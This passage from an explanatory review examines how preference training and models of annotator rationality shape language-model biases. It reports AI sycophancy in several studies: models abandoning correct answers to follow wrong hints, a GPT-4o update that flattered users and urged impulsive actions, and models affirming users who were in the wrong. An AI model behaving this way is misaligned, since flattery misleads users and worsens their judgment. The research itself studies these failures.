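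This is good evidence that preference training can add a bias. The bias looks something like wishful thinking, though it isn't one of the standard human biases. The training data contained rankings of the assistant's answers and no direct information about coins, yet the preference for harmless tasks affected a judgment of probability.

In other cases, preference training only continues a rise in bias that began earlier in training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for a random item from each of 4,442 categories, 30 times per category. They counted a prompt as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. In Olmo-3-7B, the share of biased prompts was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

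They also placed each question in 30 everyday settings. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned model always gave "Monarch", and it still did so 93% of the time in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of replies, but in only 13% in everyday settings. The share of prompts showing biases that persisted across settings rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% over all of training, so most of these biases probably date from pretraining.

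The rise at DPO fits the theory section's finding that people rate typical text more highly. But supervised fine-tuning raised the number of biased prompts by more than DPO did, and the final stage, where a program checks the answers, raised it further. The model would therefore have become more repetitive even without raters who like familiar answers.

### Following a wrong hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide the clearest evidence on sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." They measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in the hint.

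In plain text, most pretrained models already gave up correct answers to follow hints. They rarely did so in chat format, but four of the six could hardly answer the questions in that format even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to give up. When Gupta and colleagues tested the models in chat format, later training seemed to increase hint-following in four of them. In plain text, which all the models can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

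Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues also traced the behaviour to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. In three models, resetting eight heads to the state they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed. Copying the pretrained model's weights for such heads into the finished model hardly changed how often it followed hints, which suggests that later training did not build the behaviour into these heads.

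The last stage of training did make hints more effective. Their influence grew between the DPO version and the final version in 12 of 13 comparisons across the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models. This stage uses verifiable rewards, so the models became easier to mislead during training that rewarded correct answers rather than human approval. The finding may not extend far beyond multiple-choice questions, because these heads play only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers.

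### Why the studies disagree about origin

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2023 comparison measured the strength of three biases and found that it usually grew with tuning. The 2025 experiment measured which models had similar patterns of bias and found that pretraining mattered most. A pretrained model can have a bias that becomes visible only when fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions.

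The tendency to follow hints begins in pretraining, while Cheung and colleagues found the lean towards "no" only after chatbot training. Tuning can also reduce biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a study in which the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Even a bias that first appears during preference training may come from the language model that the reward model is built on rather than from annotators, as Christian and colleagues suspected of the preference for common words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Gemma and Llama. The difference in their values narrowed with training, but for one type of reward model it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. The preferences may also come from a model, as in Tulu 3, where GPT-4o judged the new comparisons. None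 of these studies of training stages varied who supplied the preferences, so none can show that a bias came from human labels.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

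OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points lower than a frank one, and the button signal scores it 1 point higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.35 points behind overall. At an optimisation strength of τ = 10, training divides the odds of flattery by 33. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer is 0.1 points ahead, and training multiplies its odds by 2.7.

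OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward signal. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery will look like an improvement in such a trial.

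The case suggests that user approval is a risky training signal unless something else limits its effect. It isn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published separate tests of each change. It also provides little evidence about paid annotators, who usually judge answers to other people's prompts and, unlike users, don't choose whether to give feedback. OpenAI doesn't say how much its primary signal depends on annotators' labels. If it does, those labels were helping to limit sycophancy.

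Sycophancy can also increase without any new training. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversation context from 38 users. Profiles summarising what a model remembered about the user had the largest effect, raising overly affirmative answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Affirmation and user ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models tell users that they acted rightly. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' replies did so about 87% of the time. The gap ranged from 38 to 55 percentage points, according to The Decoder.

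They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every selected post, but the models still affirmed the user's conduct in 51% of cases. For statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models did so in 47% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to such answers. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In a third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

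Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. But these replies also made them more convinced that they were right (by 25% in the live conversations) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 10% in the live conversations).

Training on such ratings would therefore reward affirmation, even if affirmation worsened users' judgment. The experiments had no neutral reply, so participants may have disliked criticism rather than enjoyed flattery. Cheng and colleagues think training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they can't confirm this because they tested only finished models.

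The experiments also put participants in the position of the user, whereas the Reddit readers who judged the same kind of conduct to be wrong had no stake in the disputes. Annotators who label other people's conversations may be closer to those readers. Annotators also usually compare two answers, while each participant saw only one kind of reply. An annotator who sees both kinds may notice that the affirming one ignores the other person's side.

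## Other models of human choice, tested in simulation

A developer who suspects that annotators' choices are biased can keep the labels and change the formula used to interpret them. Changing a shared β would only rescale the reward, so researchers either let β vary or replace the formula. Most tested these changes on simulated people in robot tasks or gridworlds (small maps where an agent moves from square to square), and most of this work dates from before 2025. In simulation, unlike in real labelling, the experimenter sets the true reward and so can check whether a method recovers it.

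Freedman (2026) writes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that the standard formula still dominates safety training for language models. Freedman thinks it succeeds because it accounts for people making more mistakes when two options are close in value.

### What a positive β cannot represent

No single positive β can produce the 85% rate of wrong answers in the two-option Linda problem if the right answer has the higher reward. Mixing annotators or questions with different positive βs doesn't help. For each β, the probability of choosing the right answer is above 50%, so the average is too.

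The table lists the main ways to change the formula. The second column gives the expression that goes inside the logistic function σ.

| What changes | Expression | Error it can represent | Error it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| β by type of feedback | β(type) × (r(A) − r(B)) | More slips in harder kinds of feedback | A bias in one direction |
| β by annotator | β(annotator) × (r(A) − r(B)) | Some people are less careful | A bias that most annotators share |
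| β by question | β(question) × (r(A) − r(B)) | More slips on hard questions | A predictable wrong choice on any question |
| Negative β allowed | The same, with β below 0 | An annotator who reverses every choice | An annotator who errs only on some questions |
| Bias term θ for a feature | r(A) − r(B) + θ(f(A) − f(B)) | The pull of a named feature f, such as length | A pull nobody thought to name |

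### Different β for different types of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave each type of feedback its own β. Their simulated people demonstrated a task, compared two routes through a gridworld, or stopped a robot partway along its route. To estimate β, the researchers assigned each person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that best explained the feedback. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

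With very error-prone people, this worked much better than assuming β = 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 point or that B is. B is in fact better, but the person picks A by mistake. The learner still gives B a 27% chance of being better if it assumes β = 1, but only 0.7% if it assumes β = 5, and it then needs much more evidence to recover.

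This is compatible with the earlier result that a shared β only changes the scale of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues had the learner choose among 1,000 candidate rewards of fixed size, so it couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, as a reward model for language can. When a developer combines several types of feedback, however, the ratio between their βs matters whatever the scale, because it determines which type counts for more when they conflict. A developer who collects only comparisons has a single β, which changes only the scale of the reward.

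Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases and fitted β as if their mistakes were random. With demonstrations, this improved the inferred reward when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic about their luck. Even where it helped, the result was often far worse than with a correct model of the bias. A lower β probably helps by making the learner draw weaker conclusions from misleading behaviour, without correcting for the bias.

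A study with seven real people gave similar results. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people almost always got right.

### Different β for different annotators

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most reliable annotator available is often not the best one to ask. If A is only slightly better than B, a perfectly reliable annotator picks A every time, so the developer learns which is better but not by how much. If an annotator with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time, the developer can infer that the difference in reward is about 0.5.

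The test used 21 simulated annotators whose βs ran from 0 to 4. The annotators compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether the food was vegan. At each of 100 steps, an algorithm chose the annotator whose answer it expected to improve the estimate most. This worked better than always asking the most reliable annotator or picking one at random. The algorithm tended to choose reliable annotators early, to learn which features were good or bad, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

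The algorithm needs to know every annotator's β in advance. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) estimates β from the annotators' choices, without extra calibration questions. Such a method can recover only the ratios between annotators' β values, because choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference. Suppose one annotator picks A over B 88.1% of the time and another picks it 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so if the reward difference is the same for both, the first annotator's β is twice the second's.

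That condition is strong, because an annotator who values the answers differently will seem unreliable under a method that assumes shared values. Freedman assumes the opposite, fixing β at 1 for everyone and giving each annotator a personal reward made up of a few shared components with individual weights. This represents differences in taste, but it also treats an annotator's consistent mistakes as part of what they want.

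An annotator may also be reliable only on some subjects. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on both the annotator and the question. They simulated four annotators, each with an area of expertise, and trained agents to balance a pole on a cart or make a two-legged figure walk. When each question went to the annotator with the highest β for it, instead of one chosen at random, the average score for walking rose from 259 to 890. The average score for balancing rose from 396 to 756, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard deviations over five runs were above 330.

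The researchers gave the algorithm the true βs, which no developer has. Their simulated annotators' choices also become random outside their expertise. A real annotator who can't judge a medical answer may pick the more confident one every time, and no positive β describes that behavior.

### Different β for different questions

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) applied a varying β to language. According to Horter and colleagues, Singhal's team set β by how hard each comparison was, which they estimated from signs such as the annotator's time and clicks, or from a model's prediction. They then examined whether the reward model responded to factual accuracy or to length, but did not test whether the method reduced cognitive bias.

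It could do so in some circumstances, even though no positive β can represent a bias. Suppose the two answers in each comparison differ only in vividness, and the reward model has to give vividness the same value everywhere. Half of the comparisons are easy, and on these 60% of annotators choose the less vivid answer. The other half are hard, and on these 70% choose the more vivid one. Overall, 55% of choices favour vividness, so with β = 1 throughout, its reward is +0.20. Lowering β to 0.2 on the hard comparisons reduces the influence of those labels, and the reward becomes −0.23.

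The correction worked because the annotators were biased only on hard questions. If people favor vivid answers just as much on questions that seem easy, lowering β on hard ones won't help. The Linda problem, for example, is short and feels easy, and an annotator might answer it in seconds. Lowering β on a hard question also reduces the influence of annotators who got it right.

### Negative β and bias terms

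If β can be negative, the formula can describe an annotator who usually picks the worse answer. At β = −1, a 1-point advantage lowers an answer's chance of being chosen to 27%. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, jointly estimate the rewards and a β between −1 and 1 for each annotator. Their algorithm alternates between finding the β that best fits each annotator's choices under the current rewards and updating the rewards using those βs.

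Shejole and colleagues tested their method on real comparisons with known right answers. In the larger dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people in photographs was older. The standard formula ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly and the new method 79.21%. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, though an older method for estimating reliability reached 70.0%. The photograph dataset's creators had already removed unreliable workers, so there was less to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers, the standard formula got much worse, while their method still performed well, even when 44% of workers were simulated.

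None of this protects against a bias that most people share. Reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all predicted choices the same, so a developer needs some other reason to decide which version is right. The natural assumption, that most annotators are reliable, leads to the wrong version on a set of questions like the Linda problem. The 15% who answer correctly disagree with the majority, so their βs come out negative and the method uses their correct answers as evidence for the wrong ones. A single β per annotator also can't describe someone who is sound on most questions and biased on a few.

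Shejole and colleagues summarise two earlier models with a separate term for bias. In FactorBT, an annotator sometimes judges by quality and sometimes by an irrelevant feature of the task, such as an option's position on the screen. In BARP, each annotator's choices depend on the difference in reward plus a personal bias for or against a group of items, as in the last row of the table above. If the right answer is worth 0.5 points more and vividness adds 2.23 points to the wrong one, the total is −1.73, which gives the 85% rate of wrong answers in the Linda problem.

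Such a model can therefore represent a consistent preference for the worse answer, but some of its parts are harder to estimate than others. The effect of screen position is fairly easy to estimate, because the same answer can appear on the left for one annotator and on the right for another. The effect of vividness is harder to separate from the reward, because an answer is just as vivid wherever it appears. If every annotator has the same bias, a reward of +0.5 with a bias of 2.23 predicts the same choices as a reward of −1.73 with no bias, so a developer cannot tell from the labels which is true.

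### Regret, beliefs and answers that people cannot compare

Other researchers question what people are comparing. When annotators watch clips of a robot, the usual formula adds up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, which is how much worse the robot acted than it could have done. For a clip in a predictable environment,

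regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total possible from the end)

and the chance of preferring A is σ(β(regret(B) − regret(A))).

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Starting five steps from the goal, it takes two steps towards it in clip A and two steps away from it in clip B. The total reward in each clip is −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split between them. The regret of A is 0, because the robot did as well as possible. The regret of B is 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. At β = 1, the regret formula predicts that 98% of people prefer A. Knox and colleagues collected choices from real people in a simulated delivery task and found that regret predicted those choices better than the usual formula did.

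Using regret instead of reward makes no difference for ordinary preference labels, because two complete answers to one prompt have the same starting point and nothing follows either of them. The best possible total is the same for both and cancels out, so the answers differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. The regret formula could matter when annotators judge unfinished work, such as one step of a proof or one turn in a long conversation.

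The regret model assumes that the system will act perfectly from the end of the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) replaces this assumption with the annotator's beliefs about what the system can do. An annotator who thinks a robot is skilful may prefer a short route along a cliff edge, while one with the same values who thinks it is clumsy may prefer the long way round. In an experiment with people, such beliefs did affect their choices. In simulations, annotators who assumed a perfect system often produced worse results than those with more realistic expectations. The model can represent choices caused by a false belief about the system, but not a preference for vivid or confident text.

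Sometimes a person can't rank two answers. If one reply to a grieving user is comforting and another is practical, an annotator may find neither better overall. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between such options will look error-prone, because they may choose differently each time. The standard formula treats an even split as a sign that the answers are equally good. If they were equally good, fixing a small mistake in one should make it the clear favourite, but that may not happen when people can't compare the answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a model of rationality that allows for incomparable options.

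Choices can also depend on what else is on offer, as in the decoy effect. According to *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, cognitive scientists' models of these effects are too hard to compute with, so work on learning from preferences has relied on simpler ones. The effects are most relevant when annotators rank several answers together.

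A person may also still be learning what they like, or what the labelling guidelines mean. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. An observer who knows only that the person's mistakes become rare over time can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better it is. If the person's choices instead come to follow the standard formula with a known β, the observer can also estimate the size of the differences.

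### Biases in planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a wide range of biases in people who plan several steps ahead. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions of the average of [r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the average is over the possible outcomes of the action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases.

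| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Random error |
| Chances of each outcome | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Chances of each outcome | Good outcomes seem likelier | Optimism |
| Reward r | Losses count more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | The larger of the two counts most | Attention to the peak |
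| Discount factor γ | A smaller value, or a limit on the steps considered | Short-sightedness |

The simulations also included hyperbolic discounting, in which people are less patient about the near future than about the distant future. In a common version, a reward's value is its size divided by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 per day, $10 today is worth more than $15 tomorrow (10 against 7.5), but $15 in 31 days is worth more than $10 in 30 days (0.47 against 0.32). With a constant discount factor γ, the choice would be the same in both cases.

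In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. The true reward was one of 64 possibilities. They simulated a person's behaviour for up to 30 steps and calculated how much probability a learner would give the true reward. When the learner had the correct model of the bias, it learned more about the reward from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion.

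A driving simulation shows why. A car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four reward functions, which gave different weights to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. One who planned only three steps ahead usually merged too, but went off the road to overtake when speed had enough weight, so this driver's behaviour revealed something about the reward. The paper's scores imply that the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50% with the three-step driver and 25% with the seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing.

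The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased behaviour with the standard formula at β = 10, the learner often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a large one, but the standard formula implies that they don't much want the large one.

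Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually gave better results than the standard formula, as did using the wrong model of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person. But these biases concern the future, and an annotator who compares two finished answers has no steps to plan. A bias towards vivid or agreeable text would need its own model, and a developer would have to know that bias as well as Chan and colleagues knew the ones they had programmed.

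### How much an error in the model matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

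In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on a hidden quantity θ. The person behaves as the standard model assumes, except that when θ is almost 0, they are about a billion times more likely to pick a number in a particular window one trillionth wide. This changes their overall behaviour by only about 0.1%. But if the learner's only observation falls in that window, it is overwhelming evidence that θ is almost 0, and a learner that assumes the standard model misses this evidence.

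Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points a learner happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward changes, the logarithm of the probability of each choice must curve downwards by at least some fixed amount c, so it can't fall and then rise again. This must hold for the real person as well as for the model. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between real and assumed choices

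so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

They checked this in three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Small amounts of short-sightedness or overconfidence produced small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a model to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This fits with the poor results Chan and colleagues got from the standard formula, since many of the biases they simulated were strong.

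The limit applies to error in the reward, and even a small error can reverse a language model's behaviour. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 0.2 points more than a vivid one, but annotators' bias adds 0.4 points to the vivid one. They then choose the accurate answer 45% of the time instead of 55%, and its inferred advantage falls from 0.2 to −0.2. Log-concavity holds here as long as rewards stay within a fixed range, and the error is modest. But at an optimisation strength of τ = 10, training divides the odds of the accurate answer by 7.4 when it should have multiplied them by 7.4. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the effect on behaviour because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

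### Learning the bias from data

A developer could try to learn a person's biases instead of choosing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. The network's planning could include any biases the person had.

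A person who walks past a reward may not want it, or may want it and plan badly. To tell these apart, Shah and colleagues had to either assume that the person was close to rational or supply the true reward for some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that biases are hard to learn without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues note that the method's advantage over the standard formula was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network being less dependable than exact planning.

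For preference labels, the equivalent of a task with a known reward is a comparison with a known right answer. A developer could use such comparisons to measure how strongly vividness or confidence misleads annotators, then apply the estimate to questions without a known answer. This would work only if the bias were about as strong on those questions.

### Building loss aversion into the objective

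Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also draws on the psychology of biased choice, but for a different purpose. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO* and used it to train language models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It needs only a record of whether each answer was good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparisons between answers.

The name refers to prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky describe how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their best-known estimate, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A gain of $100 then has a value of about 58, and a loss of $100 a value of about −129. A second $100 gained or lost changes the value less than the first.

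KTO replaces this curve with the logistic function, which is easier to optimise. For each answer, let r = ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)), which measures how much more likely training has made it. The reference point z is the average of r over the model's own answers, which equals the KL divergence from the starting model. Then

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(κ(r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(κ(z − r))

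and training tries to raise the average value. The number κ, which the paper calls β, sets how quickly the curve flattens. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count. If they are equal, the objective treats gains and losses alike. If λ_U is twice λ_D, then near the reference point, making a bad answer more likely costs twice as much as making a good one equally more likely gains.

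The other methods in this section treat a label as a distorted sign of what someone values, and estimate the underlying value. KTO instead uses the label without correcting it, and applies a human-like value curve to the model's outputs. If users give a thumbs-up to vivid but wrong answers, KTO makes such answers more likely.

The flattening of the curve gives some protection against isolated mistakes, because a mistaken thumbs-up has little effect once training has made the answer much less likely. At κ(r − z) = −5, the effect is 38 times smaller than at 0. The flattening does not protect against a consistent bias, because the model can easily learn to produce the answers that the labels favour, and these never reach the flat part of the curve. It can also leave a correct label with almost no effect when the answer is hard for the model to learn.

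Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation. Their tests measured general ability and answer quality, but not cognitive biases.

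## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from preference

Most of the corrections in the previous section require a description of the annotators' bias, which can't be inferred from their choices alone. In the Linda problem, for example, people would make the same choices whether they shared a bias towards the vivid answer or sincerely preferred it. A similar ambiguity arises for any behaviour, and more data doesn't remove it.

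### Two unknowns behind every choice

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person values, and the planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour.

Suppose an annotator always chooses the more vivid of two answers, even when it is less accurate. Each row of this table explains all of those choices.

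| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Vividness | Picks the answer with more of what they value |
| Accuracy | Looks for the more accurate answer, but mistakes vividness for accuracy |
| Nothing | Picks the vivid answer out of habit |
| Dullness | Picks the answer with less of what they value |

Suppose also that the annotator really values accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that an observer could not work this out goes as follows:

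1. For any reward whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. One that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour will do.
2. Watching for longer doesn't help. The argument allows the observer to know already what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Here the simplest explanation is the one that the shortest computer program can express.
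4. The explanations based on vividness, nothing and dullness are about as short as an explanation can be. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and these three add only a few instructions to a program that does so.
5. The explanation based on accuracy is longer, because it must also specify which choices are errors and how large the errors are.
6. Occam's razor therefore favours the wrong explanations.

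If we applied the explanation based on vividness to everything a person does, we would conclude that they want all of it, including every mistake. The usual assumption in RLHF is close to this, since it allows for random errors but otherwise treats choices as showing what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove step 4 for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture step 5. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human error would have to include many such details.

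One objection to step 5 is that if people really do pursue values by flawed methods, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those same values and methods. The right explanation would then be no longer than the others. Even so, Occam's razor couldn't reliably distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

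Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has played as if his hand were even better. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he is ahead. Her goals in the two cases are exact opposites. An observer could learn her goal by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she then acts on it.

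### What extra information can add

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about how rational others are and what they want, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A developer could build in similar assumptions, for instance that people are usually close to rational.

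Such an assumption can greatly affect the rewards a model infers. Shah and colleagues tried to learn simulated people's biases from data. When their neural network started out as a near-perfect planner, planning with the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the possible total. Without that start, it earned only 2.6%, even though the network was better at predicting what a perfectly rational person would do on new maps (72.4% of actions, against 63.6% with it). A model can therefore predict choices well and still be almost useless as a guide to what people value.

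The assumption that people are nearly rational fails on questions like the Linda problem, where most people choose wrongly. The alternative described in the previous section, using comparisons with known answers, doesn't need this assumption. However, these comparisons help with other questions only if people's bias is similar on those questions.

Developers can also combine several kinds of feedback. In the framework of *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), each piece of feedback excludes some possible rewards, so combining pieces leaves fewer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together narrow the possibilities further than either alone when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, but finds that most sources leave similar ambiguities. If vivid writing sways a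 reader's choice between two answers, it will probably also sway whether they give a single answer a thumbs-up.

Each new kind of feedback also needs its own assumption about how people produce it. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds at once, requires an explicit formula for each. Asking people directly what they value requires such an assumption too. Chan and colleagues point out that biases may affect what people report about their values as well as what they do, and that experimenters who misunderstand those biases would never find out.

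### Close comparisons and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the same problem in preference labels. The starting point is rational inattention, a theory in economics in which people decide how much effort to spend on information before they choose. Xing's formula is

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who choose A and the share who choose B. The true difference Δ is how much better A is than B in the judgment of someone who has considered everything relevant. The rationality parameter β measures how much people attend to Δ, and here it varies between comparisons. The default η is any pull toward one answer that doesn't depend on Δ, such as a pull from the order or format of the answers. Xing derives a similar formula from the economic theory under special conditions,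 but treats this one as a working assumption.

Three very different comparisons can produce the same labels.

| Comparison | η | β | Δ | Log-odds | Choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close: A is slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Hidden: A is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Biased: A is worse but looks better | 0.7 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | 55% |

A developer using the standard formula would conclude in all three cases that A is better by 0.2. This is right in a close comparison. In a hidden comparison, B might be a computer program with a security flaw that takes an hour to find, and the reward model would learn that the flaw hardly matters. Xing expects many such cases in safety work, where the most important faults are often hard to see.

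Hidden information can leave the reward uncertain even when people have no biases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a case in which people see only part of what a system does, and their feedback fits so many possible rewards that every behaviour is ideal under at least one of them.

### When no single reward fits the choices

A reward model gives each answer one score, so if A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 2 more than C, then A must score 3 more than C. Xing proves that a set of log-odds can come from such scores only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, for example from A to B to C and back to A.

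When β is constant and there are no defaults, every loop passes this test. When β varies between comparisons, loops usually fail. Developers fit a reward model anyway, and its ranking can be wrong even if most annotators chose the better answer in every comparison. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Log-odds | Choose the better answer |
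|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

B and C might be two proofs that differ in a single line, so that the mistake in C is obvious, while A uses another method and takes longer to check. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A is the best answer and beats both of the others, but B scores higher because it beats C so easily. At an optimisation strength of τ = 10, training would multiply the odds of B over A by 3.4.

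The result also depends on how many labels the developer collects for each pair. If the comparison of B and C had a tenth as many labels as each of the others, the rewards would be 0.53 for A and 0.26 for B, and A would rank first even though people chose in the same way.

Labels can be biased even when every loop sums to zero. If annotators share a bias that depends only on the prompt and the answer, a reward can represent it exactly, as the theory section explains. With a constant β, every loop then sums to zero, so this test misses the kind of bias that should worry a developer most.

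Xing also proves that labels can't separate reward, attention and defaults. A developer can propose any true values and any levels of attention, and setting

η = observed log-odds − β × proposed difference

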